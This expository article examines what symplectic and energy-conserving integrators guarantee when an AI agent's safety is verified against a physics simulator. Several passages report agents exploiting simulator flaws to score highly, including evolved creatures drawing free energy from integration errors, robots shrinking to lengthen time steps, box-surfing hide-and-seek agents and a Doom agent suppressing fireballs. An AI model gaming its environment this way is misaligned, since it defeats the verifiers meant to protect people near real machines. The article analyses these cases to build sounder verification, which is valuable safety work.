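# What a guaranteed energy bound certifies when an agent is verified against a physics model

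## What an energy bound is and why a verifier would want one

An energy bound is a proved upper limit on the energy of a simulated mechanical system. The designers of some physics simulators can prove that a quantity close to the system's energy stays nearly constant, or never rises, over a very long run of steps. Astronomers and chemists were the first to value these simulators, because they have to follow planets and molecules through many cycles. The bound is also useful when engineers check an AI agent, such as a robot's controller, against a simulator before the agent runs real equipment. A limit on energy also limits speed, and much of a machine's danger comes from fast, heavy objects, so an energy bound looks like the start of a safety argument.

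A simulator without such a limit can create energy from nothing. In the 1990s Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, bred virtual creatures by simulated evolution, scoring each on how well it moved and making the next generation from the best. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that his simulator at first computed motion by Euler's method, the simplest one, which worked well at ordinary speeds but made larger errors when parts moved fast. When Sims bred for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors supplied "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds until he repaired the simulator.

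### Where the free energy came from

A weight on a spring is enough to show the mechanism. Its kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is p²/2m, where m is the mass and p the momentum (mass times velocity). Its potential energy, which depends only on position, is kq²/2, where q is the distance from rest and k the stiffness of the spring. The sum, written as a function of position and momentum, is the Hamiltonian:

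H(q, p) = p²/2m + kq²/2

Without friction or outside forces, the total energy H stays constant as the weight slows while the spring stretches and speeds up as it recoils. The Hamiltonian also determines the motion. Position q changes at the rate p/m and momentum p at the rate −kq, so the weight oscillates with angular frequency ω = √(k/m).

A computer advances this motion in jumps. The rule for one jump is the integrator, and the time it covers is the time step, h. Euler's method takes the rates at the start of the step and holds them fixed until the end:

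q′ = q + hp/m  and  p′ = p − hkq

Putting the new values into H and multiplying out, the terms in h cancel and the terms in h² do not:

H′ = (1 + h²ω²) H

The energy therefore grows at every step, regardless of the state or the step size. States of equal energy form a closed curve around the rest position, and Euler's method moves along the tangent, which always leads outside the curve. *Harmonic motion*, a lecture page from Durham University's particle-physics institute (IPPP), derives the same growth for a pendulum with small swings.

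With a step of 0.01 seconds and ω = 10 per second, each step adds 1% to the energy, which grows about 21,000-fold in ten simulated seconds. At ω = 1, it grows by only about a tenth over the same time. The growth rate is roughly hω² per second, so a part that oscillates ten times as fast gains energy at a hundred times the rate. Sims's creatures were not springs, but this dependence on frequency shows why quick twitching would help them when slow paddling would not. A shorter step doesn't fully solve the problem, because halving the step only halves the growth rate, and a fast enough twitch can make up the difference.

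### World model, specification and verifier

A simulator fault that an animated swimmer exploits does no harm, but the same fault matters more when a safety guarantee depends on the simulator. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which a guarantee can depend on a simulator in this way. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the agent affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance by requiring that a robot's gripper never enter the space where a person stands. A verifier then proves that the agent meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the world model cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much.

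The guarantee therefore holds only relative to the world model. If the simulator gets a motion wrong, the verifier's proof is still valid for the simulated motion, but the energy bound may not hold for the real one.

Engineers can tolerate small simulation errors for most purposes, but not when training an agent that optimizes, because training searches for whatever raises the agent's score, and a simulator error can raise it as well as real skill can. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that a reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error, will inevitably find and exploit even the tiniest inaccuracies. No one has proved that this is inevitable, but there are many recorded cases. Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots that Nick Cheney and co-workers evolved in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies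 made of fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the resulting long steps let them draw free energy from the simulated ground. A proof that assumed a short step would not have applied, because the design being tested controlled the step length.

Agents trained with newer methods still exploit flaws in their simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from modern machine learning, including hide-and-seek agents that "surfed" on boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. It also describes an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game *Doom*. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters' fireballs from forming, which no player can do in the game itself.

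Testing a simulator for accuracy gives weak protection against this, because the tests cover only recorded states and the agent can reach others. In the pilot for *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), the simulators were neural networks trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. They predicted unseen recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Controllers trained in the single-network simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes when physics replaced the learned model. A survey by Yu (2026), *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes more generally that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish the safety of a world model.

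A verifier would want an energy bound mainly because the bound rests on a theorem about the integrator, so it holds in every state that meets the theorem's conditions, including states that nobody thought to test. However hard an agent searches those states, it will find no free energy beyond the stated margin, though it may still find other errors.

### Three kinds of guarantee

"Energy-preserving" and "energy-stable" can refer to quite different promises. The strongest is that the integrator conserves H exactly. Discrete gradient methods do this by replacing the force with the slope of the potential energy V between the old and new positions:

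p′ = p − h [V(q′) − V(q)]/(q′ − q)  and  q′ = q + h(p + p′)/2m

The change in kinetic energy is (p′ − p)(p′ + p)/2m. Substituting the two rules gives −[V(q′) − V(q)], which exactly cancels the change in potential energy, so total energy is conserved. *Energy and quadratic invariants preserving integrators of Gaussian type* (2010) describes this conservation as holding for any step size. In practice, it holds only "up to round-off errors", as *Energy-preserving numerical schemes of high accuracy for one-dimensional Hamiltonian systems* (2010) notes. The simulator must also solve for the new values at each step, usually to some tolerance, because they appear on both sides of the equations.

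Symplectic integrators make a weaker promise about energy in return for another property. They preserve the geometric structure of frictionless mechanics; with one position and one momentum, this means that a patch of starting states keeps its area as it moves. The simplest of them, symplectic Euler, differs from Euler's method in one detail: it updates the momentum first and uses the new momentum to update the position. For the spring, the quantity it conserves is

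H̃ = H − (hω²/2) qp

This quantity is a modified energy, H̃, which differs from H by at most hω/2 times H. On the spring, H̃ is conserved exactly, so H stays within a fixed band instead of climbing. For mechanical systems in general, a theorem shows only that a modified energy drifts very little per step if the step is short enough.

*Why geometric integration?* (2016) reports a 1988 result of Ge and Marsden that rules out having both properties at once for Hamiltonian systems in general, so a designer has to choose between them.

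The remaining bound guarantees that energy never rises. Implicit Euler, which uses the rates at the end of each step instead of those at the start, meets this bound on the spring because it divides the energy by 1 + h²ω² at every step. The table compares the four integrators on the same spring with hω = 0.1 and a starting energy of 1.

| Integrator | Promise for the spring | Energy after 1,000 steps |
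|---|---|---|
| Euler | none | about 21,000 |
| Discrete gradient | H constant | 1 |
| Symplectic Euler | H̃ constant | between 0.90 and 1.11 |
| Implicit Euler | H never rises | about 0.00005 |

The last row shows that an upper limit on energy can mislead, although it sounds cautious. The simulated weight loses half its energy in 70 steps, little more than one oscillation, while a real weight with little friction keeps swinging. A verifier that trusted this simulator could pass an agent that releases the weight near a person, because in the simulation the weight soon comes to rest. Euler's method adds energy instead, which would make the verifier reject harmless agents and let an agent rely on energy that the real machine does not have.

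Widely used simulators may offer none of the three. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, examined Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that comes with Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments. Acrobot uses RK4, a popular integrator that combines four estimates of the rates in each step, with a step of 0.2 seconds. At that step size the relative energy drift is 3.55 × 10⁻³, which disturbs conservation more than a 30% error in a link's mass or length would. At 0.05 seconds the drift falls to 4.19 × 10⁻⁶. That may be small enough for many purposes, but it was measured on particular runs and does not bound the drift on runs an agent might seek out.

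### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Each of these promises concerns a number inside a computer, while the person standing next to the robot cares about the robot. Between the two lie four separate claims:

1. The modified energy of the simulated system stays bounded.
2. The physical energy of the simulated system, H itself, stays bounded.
3. The simulated motion is safe.
4. The real motion is safe.

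Each step down the list needs its own argument. (An integrator that conserves H exactly, or never lets it rise, starts at the second line.)

A bound on the modified energy H̃ limits the physical energy only if we know how far apart the two can be. On the spring with hω = 0.1, they differ by at most 5%, so the physical energy can rise to at most about 1.11 times its starting value. The gap grows with the step size and the spring's stiffness. At hω = 2, the estimate gives no limit on the physical energy, even though symplectic Euler still conserves H̃ exactly.

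Safety specifications mostly concern positions, speeds and forces, which an energy limit restricts only indirectly. A 1 kg puck sliding without friction on a level table with half a joule of energy moves at 1 m/s. Its energy stays constant, but it will eventually cross any line in its path. Correct energy doesn't guarantee correct timing either. *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of Hairer, Lubich and Wanner's textbook on geometric numerical integration, follows a planet around its sun with symplectic Euler. The energy error stays bounded while the error in the computed state grows in proportion to time, so a verifier would know roughly which orbit the planet is on but gradually lose track of its position along that orbit. An agent also pushes on things, and its motors add energy that no conservation theorem covers. When simulated objects touch, the routines that keep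 them from overlapping can also add energy and throw them apart.

The last step is from the simulator to the real world. If a user enters half an object's true mass, the simulator can still conserve energy perfectly, but the real object will have twice the computed kinetic energy at the same speed. Building physical laws into a learned model doesn't necessarily make it more faithful either. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained 84 neural-network models of Acrobot and penalized most of them, to varying degrees, for breaking exact physical constraints. The predictions stayed close to the truth for about 46 steps, and no penalty strength extended that period.

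*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). An energy theorem helps with verification. We need measurements to tell whether the simulator resembles the machine on the factory floor, and the answer depends on how long the claim has to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, we can have a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in a proof over n steps. For a simulator taking 1,000 steps a second, with one chance in 100,000 of error at each, the rule supports 99% confidence for the first second and about 55% for the first minute.

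## Stating the bound: which energy, what step size, how long

To use an energy bound, a verifier needs to know which energy it limits, what step size it assumes, and how long it holds (its horizon). For symplectic integrators, the answers come from backward error analysis. In this method, we look for a slightly different system whose exact motion passes through the simulated points, rather than working out how far the simulated motion strays from the true one, as in ordinary error analysis. If the different system has its own energy, the simulation conserves that energy.

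### A nearby system with its own energy

Let y stand for the whole state, all positions and momenta together, and f(y) for the rate at which the state changes. We look for a corrected rate

f̃(y) = f(y) + h f₁(y) + h² f₂(y) + …

such that following f̃ exactly for a time h has the same effect as one step of the integrator. To find the corrections, we expand both results in powers of h and match them term by term. Reich (1999), in *Backward Error Analysis for Numerical Integrators*, does this by recursion: each new term removes the leading part of the mismatch that the earlier terms left.

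For the spring in the previous section, Euler's method has the correction f₁ = (ω²/2)y, which pushes the state directly away from rest and so produces the energy growth we found there. For symplectic Euler, f₁ is a frictionless motion with energy −(ω²/2)qp. Adding h times this energy to H gives the modified energy H̃ that we stated earlier without derivation.

The same happens in general. Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017), in *Dynamics, Numerical Analysis, and Some Geometry*, explain that every correction for a symplectic integrator is a frictionless motion with its own energy, so the corrected system has the energy

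H̃ = H + hH₁ + h²H₂ + …

Hairer and Lubich note in *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators* that the series of corrections usually diverges, so we have to cut it off, ideally after about 1/h terms, where h is the step size. The computed points then lie almost exactly on a trajectory of the nearby system.

### The theorem and its conditions

Benettin and Giorgilli put a number on "almost" in 1994. In the form that Gauckler and colleagues give, one step of the integrator differs from the exact motion of the nearby system by at most

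C h e^(−c/h)

where C and c do not depend on the step size. The modified energy therefore changes by an amount of this order per step. After n steps, which cover a time t = nh, the changes add up to at most a constant times t e^(−c/h). As long as t is below e^(c/2h), the total stays of order e^(−c/2h). Halving the step squares this horizon.

The physical energy H differs from H̃ by an amount of order hʳ, where r is the order of the integrator (1 for symplectic Euler, 2 for the leapfrog method described below). So H stays within a band of that width for the same exponentially long time. All of this depends on five conditions:

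- **The energy is analytic.** Near every state, H equals a convergent power series. A force that switches on abruptly at some distance breaks this condition.
- **The integrator is symplectic, and H alone drives the motion.** The basic theorem has no place for friction or motors.
- **The step size is constant.**
- **The step is short compared with the fastest motion.** The constant c is inversely proportional to L, the local limit on how sharply f changes from state to state. In an oscillating system L is the highest frequency, so the theorem is useful only if hL is much smaller than 1. Stiff contact forces often set that frequency.
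- **The computed motion stays in a compact set**, a closed and bounded region of states, for the whole run.

The last condition looks circular, because we want to use the energy bound itself to show that the motion stays in the region. This works only if the energy at the region's edge is higher than the motion can reach.

If the energy is smooth but not analytic, a weaker result remains. Hairer, in *Long-time integration of non-stiff and oscillatory Hamiltonian systems*, stops the series for leapfrog after a fixed number of corrections, N, and finds an energy error of order

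(hω)² + tω(hω)^(2N+1)

where ω is the highest frequency. The horizon is then a power of 1/h instead of an exponential. Once hω is near 1, this analysis gives no information about long runs.

### A theorem without a number

An "exponentially long" horizon is not yet a number of seconds. For that we need C and c for the system at hand, and these are usually unknown. Reich did work out explicit constants, which he called "rather pessimistic". In his version the mismatch per step contains the factor e^(−γ/h), with

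γ = R/(300 e M)

Here M is an upper bound on the size of the rates within a distance R of the region, with positions and momenta allowed to take complex values. For a spring with unit mass and stiffness, M is at least R, so γ is at most 0.0012. The exponent then passes 1 only for step sizes below 0.0012, which means more than about 5,000 steps per oscillation. The next calculation shows that leapfrog keeps its energy bounded on this spring for any step size below 2, a limit more than 1,600 times larger.

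*On an Asymptotic Method for Computing the Modified Energy for Symplectic Methods* (Moan and Niesen, 2013) states a later version of the theorem whose exponent can be over a thousand times larger, but it holds in the limit of short steps and has an unspecified factor in front. A safety argument that cites only the theorem therefore has no time horizon that anyone could check.

### The spring in full

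For the spring, we can find the conserved quantity exactly and skip the theorem. We use leapfrog, the standard integrator of molecular dynamics, which updates position ("drift") and momentum ("kick") in turn. With unit mass and stiffness, ω = 1. We call the step τ; for any other spring, τ stands for hω. The drift-kick-drift version moves the position half a step, updates the momentum with the force there, and moves the position another half step:

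q½ = q + τp/2,  p′ = p − τq½,  q′ = q½ + τp′/2

Substituting each line into the next gives

q′ = (1 − τ²/2)q + τ(1 − τ²/4)p
p′ = (1 − τ²/2)p − τq

Now square both lines, multiply the second by (1 − τ²/4) and add them. The products qp cancel, and because (1 − τ²/2)² + τ²(1 − τ²/4) = 1, what remains is

q′² + (1 − τ²/4)p′² = q² + (1 − τ²/4)p²

In exact arithmetic, leapfrog keeps the spring's state (q, p) on a fixed ellipse at every step, whereas the true motion follows a circle, on which q² + p² is constant.

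The difference can matter for safety. Suppose the weight starts at the middle with q = 0 and p = 1, and τ = 1. The conserved quantity is 0.75, so the simulated position can never exceed √0.75 = 0.866. This run visits only six points, the farthest at 0.75. The real weight reaches 1. If a person stands at 0.9, a verifier that relied on the simulator's bound would wrongly conclude that the weight cannot reach them.

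For other starting states, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose the weight starts at rest with q = 1, and τ = 1.9. The conserved quantity is 1 and the factor (1 − τ²/4) is 0.0975, so the bound allows p² to reach 10.3. The true value never exceeds 1, so the bound allows about ten times the true peak kinetic energy. After only two steps, the simulated kinetic energy is 9.4 times the true peak, which is close to the bound.

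The factor is zero at τ = 2 and negative for τ > 2. When it is negative, the ellipse becomes a hyperbola, along which position and momentum can grow without limit while the conserved quantity stays exactly constant.

The kick-drift-kick version, which starts and ends with half a momentum update, swaps the two roles. It conserves

(1 − τ²/4)q² + p²

With τ = 1 and a start at rest at q = 1, the simulated p² cannot exceed 0.75, so the bound understates the real spring's peak kinetic energy by 25%. Both versions are symplectic, and both bounds are exact for the simulated spring. Either bound can still be too low for the real spring, depending on the start and on whether the specification limits position or speed.

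For the spring, dividing the bound by 1 − τ²/4 makes it safe, because neither version understates the squared position or squared momentum by more than this factor. With a step of one millisecond, the correction is 1% for a part that vibrates at 32 cycles per second. At 318 cycles per second, τ reaches 2 and no finite correction is enough.

*On the Nonlinear Stability of Symplectic Integrators* (McLachlan, Perlmutter and Quispel, 2001) derives the modified energy for drift-kick-drift in closed form. It equals the conserved quantity above times a constant. Readers who check it should use the closed forms, because the two power series printed beside them are swapped.

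### The leading correction for other forces

Few systems are as simple as a spring. For an object of mass m with velocity v in a potential V(q), McLachlan and colleagues give the leading correction for integrators of order 2. In one dimension it is

H̃ = H + h²[αV″(q)v² + βV′(q)²/m] + terms in h⁴ and beyond

The α term depends on how fast the force changes along the path, and the β term depends on the size of the force. The coefficients α and β depend only on the integrator. With several coordinates, V″ becomes the matrix of second derivatives, taken along the velocity, and the β term sums each squared force component divided by its mass.

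If we write H₂ for the bracket, the near-constancy of H̃ gives the physical energy at any later moment:

H(now) ≈ H(start) + h²[H₂(start) − H₂(now)]

A verifier can estimate how much the energy varies by finding the largest and smallest values of H₂ in the region. For example, a pendulum with H = p²/2 − cos q that starts at the bottom with p = 1 should swing to exactly 60°. With drift-kick-drift, H₂ is −1/24 at the start and about 1/16 at the turning point, so the simulated pendulum turns with 0.104h² less energy than it should have. At h = 0.5, it reaches only about 58.3°.

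The table compares both versions of leapfrog with the midpoint rule, a symplectic integrator that evaluates the rates halfway between the old and new states. The spring columns give limits at τ = 1, and the pendulum column gives leading-order estimates at h = 0.5.

| Integrator | α | β | Spring: farthest position from q = 0, p = 1 | Spring: peak kinetic energy from rest, relative to the true peak | Pendulum: largest angle |
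|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | – | – | 1 | 1 | 60° |
| Drift-kick-drift leapfrog | −1/24 | 1/12 | 0.866 | 1.33 | 58.3° |
| Kick-drift-kick leapfrog | 1/12 | −1/24 | 1.155 | 0.75 | 61.9° |
| Midpoint rule | −1/24 | −1/24 | 1 | 1 | 59.8° |

The midpoint rule does best here, but it needs an equation solved at every step, which leapfrog avoids.

The formula is only an estimate until someone bounds the terms in h⁴ and beyond. *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE* (Corless, 2025) works out the terms up to h⁴ for leapfrog on the Hénon–Heiles system, a simplified model of a star moving in a galaxy. The expressions already fill several lines for two coordinates, and a robot arm has more coordinates and a more complicated energy.

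### Measuring the modified energy instead

For larger systems we can compute the value of H̃ along a run without ever writing down its formula. The idea, due to Skeel and co-workers, starts from an identity. If the energy is purely quadratic, as on the spring, then at every moment

H = (p·q̇ − q·ṗ)/2

where the dots mark rates of change. The simulated points lie almost exactly on a trajectory of the nearby system, so inserting the rates along that trajectory gives H̃. We can estimate these rates from neighbouring points, for instance q̇ from (qₙ₊₁ − qₙ₋₁)/2h. On the unit spring with drift-kick-drift, this crude estimate already gives ½[q² + (1 − τ²/4)p²], which is exactly the conserved quantity. For other potentials the simulator also keeps a running total that makes up for the part of the energy that is not quadratic.

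Moan and Niesen sharpen the estimate by combining differences over increasingly wide spans of steps, and they prove that its error can be made exponentially small. They then measured the drift in the modified energy H̃ for leapfrog on a pendulum, a planet orbiting a sun, and the Hénon–Heiles system. In all three, the drift shrank with the step size as the theorem predicts. For the planet, the drift was much larger on elongated orbits than on nearly circular ones, and the simulation became unstable beyond a certain elongation that depended on the step size. H̃ deviated most when the planet passed close to the sun and largely recovered afterwards, so a check at the end of the run would have missed the largest deviation.

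Monitoring can expose a bad step size, but a good result at one step size does not show that every shorter step is safe. Corless ran leapfrog on the Hénon–Heiles system with very long steps. At h = 1.175, the physical energy stayed within 0.006 of its initial value. At h = 1.234, the motion looked chaotic, although the true motion from that start is not, and the energy sometimes varied by twice its initial value. At h = 1.266, the simulation was orderly again although the step was longer, and H̃ (up to the h⁴ term) was constant to within 0.001.

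If the argument rests on a finite set of simulated runs, the verifier can compute H̃ at every step and reject any run in which H̃ leaves the agreed band. Like the drift measurement in the Acrobot simulator, this monitoring covers only the runs that were checked, so we still need a proof to cover all the runs an agent might produce.

### Rounding

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. Moan and Niesen used 120-digit arithmetic to keep rounding error out of their measurements, but it still appeared on the Hénon–Heiles system once the step fell below 0.05. Ordinary double precision carries about 16 digits, so with short steps, rounding will usually change the modified energy more than the exponentially small drift does. The horizon then depends on the arithmetic.

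Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, rigorously bounded this effect for a short C program that runs kick-drift-kick leapfrog on the unit spring in single precision, which carries about seven digits. The program starts at rest at q = 1 and takes 1,000 steps of 1/32. They used Coq, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that the computed state stays within 0.0308 of the true one. The finite step size accounts for up to 0.0306 of this and rounding for at most 0.00014.

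The theorem concerns the state, but we can turn it into an energy bound in two ways. First, if the state is within 0.0308 of the true one, the energy can exceed its starting value by at most 6.3%. Second, we can use the conserved quantity. In exact arithmetic, the energy under kick-drift-kick from this start never exceeds its initial value, so only rounding error can push it higher, by at most 0.03%. The second bound is about 200 times tighter because it excludes errors along the orbit, which change the timing but hardly affect the energy.

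Rounding errors still accumulate. Each single-precision step in this program adds an error of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. If we measure distances so that the conserved ellipse becomes a circle, old errors do not grow, and the total after a million steps is at most about 0.14. That is large for a spring that moves between −1 and 1. Double precision is about 500 million times finer. At 1,000 steps a second, simulating the same spring for a year would accumulate an error of less than 0.00001.

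### Variable steps

Many simulators save time by taking long steps when little is happening and short ones when things move fast. The theorem then no longer applies. Gauckler and colleagues warn that symplectic integrators lose all their benefits under standard step size control. This is because H̃ depends on h, so changing the step size also changes the quantity the simulator conserves.

Changing the step size during a run can add energy to the spring even though every step is symplectic. Suppose the weight starts at rest at q = 1 and drift-kick-drift uses τ = 0.518, so that exactly three steps bring the weight to the middle. These steps conserve q² + 0.933p², so the weight arrives with p² = 1/0.933 = 1.072. The integrator then switches to very short steps, which conserve q² + p² almost exactly, and the weight comes to rest on the far side at q² = 1.072. The long steps resume for the way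 back to the middle. Repeating this pattern raises the energy by 7.2% every half oscillation, which quadruples it after ten full oscillations.

The trick works because the steps on the way in differ from those on the way out. A standard controller can produce this difference because it chooses each step from the errors of past ones, as Tapley (2025) points out in *Explicit invariant-preserving integration of differential equations using homogeneous projection*. Even if the step size depends only on the current state, *TRACE* (2024), a paper on a code for close encounters between planets, shows that the step is symplectic only for special choices of the rule. *Multiple timestep reversible N-body integrators for close encounters in planetary systems* (2024) adds that leapfrog also stops being reversible, so running the simulation backwards no longer retraces its path.

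Some methods do allow the step size to vary. Reich replaces time with an artificial clock whose rate depends on position, in a way that keeps the rescaled system frictionless. A symplectic integrator then takes constant steps of this clock, and the theorem applies again. The conserved quantity becomes ρ(q)[H − H(start)], where ρ is the real time that passes per unit of artificial time. The same error in this quantity therefore allows a larger error in H where ρ is small, which is where the simulator takes its shortest steps. Hairer and Söderlind's method keeps the simulation reversible by letting the step size evolve along with the state, but Tapley notes that it does not directly control the error of each step.

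A designer can also give up symplecticity and restore the energy after every step. Tapley's method does this by rescaling the state. For many energies, the rescaling has a simple formula and works with any step size. On the spring, we would take an Euler step and then shrink q and p until H is back at its old value. The energy is then correct by construction, so we can no longer detect wrong motion from an energy error, as Corless did.

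The simplest option for a verifier is to require a fixed step size that the agent cannot influence the way the soft robots in the previous section could.

### Right energy, wrong moment

The rescaled Euler method also shows that a method can conserve energy exactly and still get the timing wrong. At hω = 1, the true spring moves through 57.3° of its cycle in each step, but the rescaled method moves through only 45°, so each oscillation takes 27% too long.

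Leapfrog makes the same kind of error on a smaller scale. On the spring, it runs fast by a fraction of about τ²/24. At τ = 0.1, the energy stays within 0.25% of its starting value however long the run, but the timing error keeps growing. After 1,200 oscillations, the simulated weight is on the opposite side from the real one. A bound on how far the weight swings still holds with a small correction, but a claim that the weight will be on the left when someone passes on the right does not.

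For systems like the planet in the previous section, the error in the state grows only in proportion to time, and Hairer, Lubich and Wanner list this slow growth among leapfrog's advantages in their review of the method. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially. Tupper (2018), in *A Conjecture about Molecular Dynamics*, used leapfrog with a step of 0.01 to simulate 100 particles that attract and repel one another. The energy was well conserved over 100 units of time, but the computed path of a single particle was completely wrong after about 1.2. With a step ten times shorter, the path stayed accurate until about 2.5, and even a step of 0.00001 did not seem to give an accurate path up to time 5. Each tenfold increase in computing effort kept the path accurate for only a little longer.

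Averages seem to be more reliable. Tupper found virtually the same spread of particle displacements over many random starts at every step size he compared. He presents this agreement as a conjecture, and Corless also calls the accuracy of such long-run statistics an open problem. Even a proof would be of limited use for safety, because a specification usually has to hold for the worst start, not just on average. A verifier that has only the energy bound must therefore allow for every state whose energy is within the bound, at every moment of the horizon.

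## From bounded energy to a bound on where the system can go

A bound on energy limits position because kinetic energy cannot be negative. If the total energy H is at most E, the potential energy V(q) is at most E, so the system can only be at positions where V(q) ≤ E. Physicists call this set of positions the Hill region. For example, a marble released from rest inside a bowl cannot climb above its starting height. The bound also limits momentum, because the kinetic energy is at most E minus the lowest value of V. The combinations of position and momentum that satisfy H ≤ E form the sublevel set of H at E.

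The whole sublevel set is often too large to be useful. If the bowl stands on a table, the marble would have less potential energy on the floor, so the sublevel set includes the floor. But the marble can't get there without crossing the rim, so we only need the connected piece that contains the starting state. A verifier finds the lowest point the system could cross to leave that piece and takes the potential energy there as the escape energy. If the system starts with less energy than this, it can't leave. The piece must also be bounded in both position and momentum. This fails if V falls without limit somewhere inside, as it does near an idealized sun.

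### Breaking the circle

A real marble passes through every height on its way to the rim, but a simulated one jumps from state to state. The theorem on the modified energy H̃ also assumes the confinement that the verifier wants to prove. This assumption is still standard and appears in the review *Splitting Methods for differential equations* (2024) and in *Structure-Preserving Integrators for Locally Conformally Symplectic Systems* (2026).

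We can avoid the circularity by looking at the moment of first exit. Suppose the simulated system does leave the region at some step, and consider the last state before that. Every state up to then was inside, so the theorem applied to every step so far. We now need three facts:

1. **An energy barrier.** Every state inside the region but within a distance d of its edge has an energy of at least E_b, which is higher than the starting energy.
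2. **A small enough drift.** Take the largest gap between H and H̃, double it, and add the drift of H̃ over the whole horizon. The sum is less than E_b minus the starting energy.
3. **A short step.** No step moves the state farther than d.

Suppose the system leaves within the horizon. Its last state before the exit lies within d of the edge, because the step is short, and so has an energy of at least E_b. But the small drift keeps the energy of that state below E_b. This is a contradiction, so the system does not leave within the horizon.

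Suppose a unit mass moves in the potential V(q) = q²/2 − q³/3, which has a well with its bottom at q = 0 and a rim of height 1/6 at q = 1. The potential falls forever beyond the rim and keeps rising to the left of the well. The mass starts with an energy of 0.15 and is simulated by drift-kick-drift leapfrog with h = 0.1. While its energy is below 0.165, the mass moves less than 0.06 per step, so it can only cross the rim from a position between 0.94 and 1. The potential energy there is at least 0.1649, which is 0.0149 above the starting energy. The leading correction from the previous section takes up about 0.0006 of this margin, leaving 0.0143 for drift. If the verifier can show that H̃ drifts by at most 10⁻⁹ per step, the mass stays in the well for at least 14 million steps.

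The short step matters even if the integrator conserves energy exactly. Suppose the discrete gradient method from the first section simulates the same mass from the bottom of the well, with an energy of 0.15 and a step of 3.65, a little under half an oscillation. Its equations then have two solutions, one at q = 0.75 and the other at q = 1.2, both with an energy of exactly 0.15. The second is beyond the rim, so if the solver returns it, the mass has escaped without having enough energy to cross the rim.

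*On the arbitrarily long-term stability of conservative methods* (2016) proves that sufficiently short steps prevent such jumps if the integrator conserves energy exactly and its displacement per step has a uniform bound. Every computed state then stays close to the closed-off piece. The required step size does not depend on the number of steps, so the horizon is unlimited in exact arithmetic. A symplectic integrator has a finite horizon because its energy drift eventually exceeds the margin.

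In discrete time, a sublevel set may not be in one piece. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs an energy-like function for a simple stable discrete-time system. The function proves that the system settles to rest, yet every sublevel set of the function consists of separate pieces. A verifier that takes such a function from a discrete-time proof therefore has to check the shape of the sublevel set as well as its size.

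The first-exit idea also works in much larger systems. *Fully discrete backward error analysis for the midpoint rule* (2025) applies it to the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, a wave equation that the computer solves on a grid of points. For small starting waves, the modified energy limits the size of the wave, so the computed wave stays small for a long time. The result requires a time step no larger than a constant times the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing cuts the largest allowed step to a quarter.

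A proof about computed states does not cover the moments between them. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) treats the same problem for controllers that update at fixed intervals, and notes that meeting a safety condition only at the updates is not enough. The remedy is a margin that covers whatever can happen in between. If an object moves at up to 1 m/s and the simulator uses 1 ms steps, a position margin of 1 mm is enough.

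### The Hénon–Heiles system at its escape energy

What happens without an energy margin? McLachlan and colleagues tested this on the Hénon–Heiles system, which has two coordinates and the potential

V = (q₁² + q₂²)/2 + q₁²q₂ − q₂³/3

The well in the last example is the slice of this potential at q₁ = 0. The full potential has three passes, or lowest points on the way out, all at height 1/6. At an energy of exactly 1/6, the Hill region around the centre is an equilateral triangle with a pass at each corner. The true motion stays inside the triangle because a mass with this energy stops at a pass and never gets over it. With slightly more energy, all three corners open.

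McLachlan and colleagues ran drift-kick-drift leapfrog from two initial conditions with this energy. The trajectory that started at the centre with p = (1/√6, 1/√6) stayed bounded even with a step of 0.75. The one that started at rest on the edge of the triangle, at q = (0.1, −0.5), escaped with steps of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.1.

The leading correction to the energy, h²(αp·V″p + β|V′|²), explains the difference. The correction is zero at the passes, where the mass is at rest and feels no force, so in the modified energy the passes still have a height of 1/6. The starting states do change, by these amounts:

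| Start | Drift-kick-drift (α = −1/24, β = 1/12) | Kick-drift-kick (α = 1/12, β = −1/24) | Midpoint rule (α = β = −1/24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre, moving | −0.014h² | +0.028h² | −0.014h² |
| On the edge, at rest | +0.046h² | −0.023h² | −0.023h² |

A positive number means the start has more modified energy than the passes, so the simulated mass can escape. At h = 0.1, the edge start has only 0.3% more modified energy than the passes, but the mass still escaped. Shortening the step reduces this excess but never eliminates it.

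The signs of α and β decide the outcome because each coefficient governs one of the two starts. At the centre the force is zero, so only the α term remains, and V″ is positive there. At rest the velocity is zero, so only the β term remains. An integrator can therefore hold every start at the escape energy only if both coefficients are zero or negative, but each version of leapfrog has one positive coefficient.

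The midpoint rule has two negative coefficients, but its α term is still positive near the passes in directions where V″ is negative. McLachlan and colleagues therefore looked for the largest correction at each position over all directions of motion. For the midpoint rule, this maximum is negative throughout the triangle except at the three corners, where it is zero. So for short steps, every trajectory that starts at the escape energy stays bounded for an exponentially long time. However, the rule narrowly fails this test in one well of the potential −q²/2 − q³ + q⁴, where the correction reaches 5/12288 at q = 1/4.

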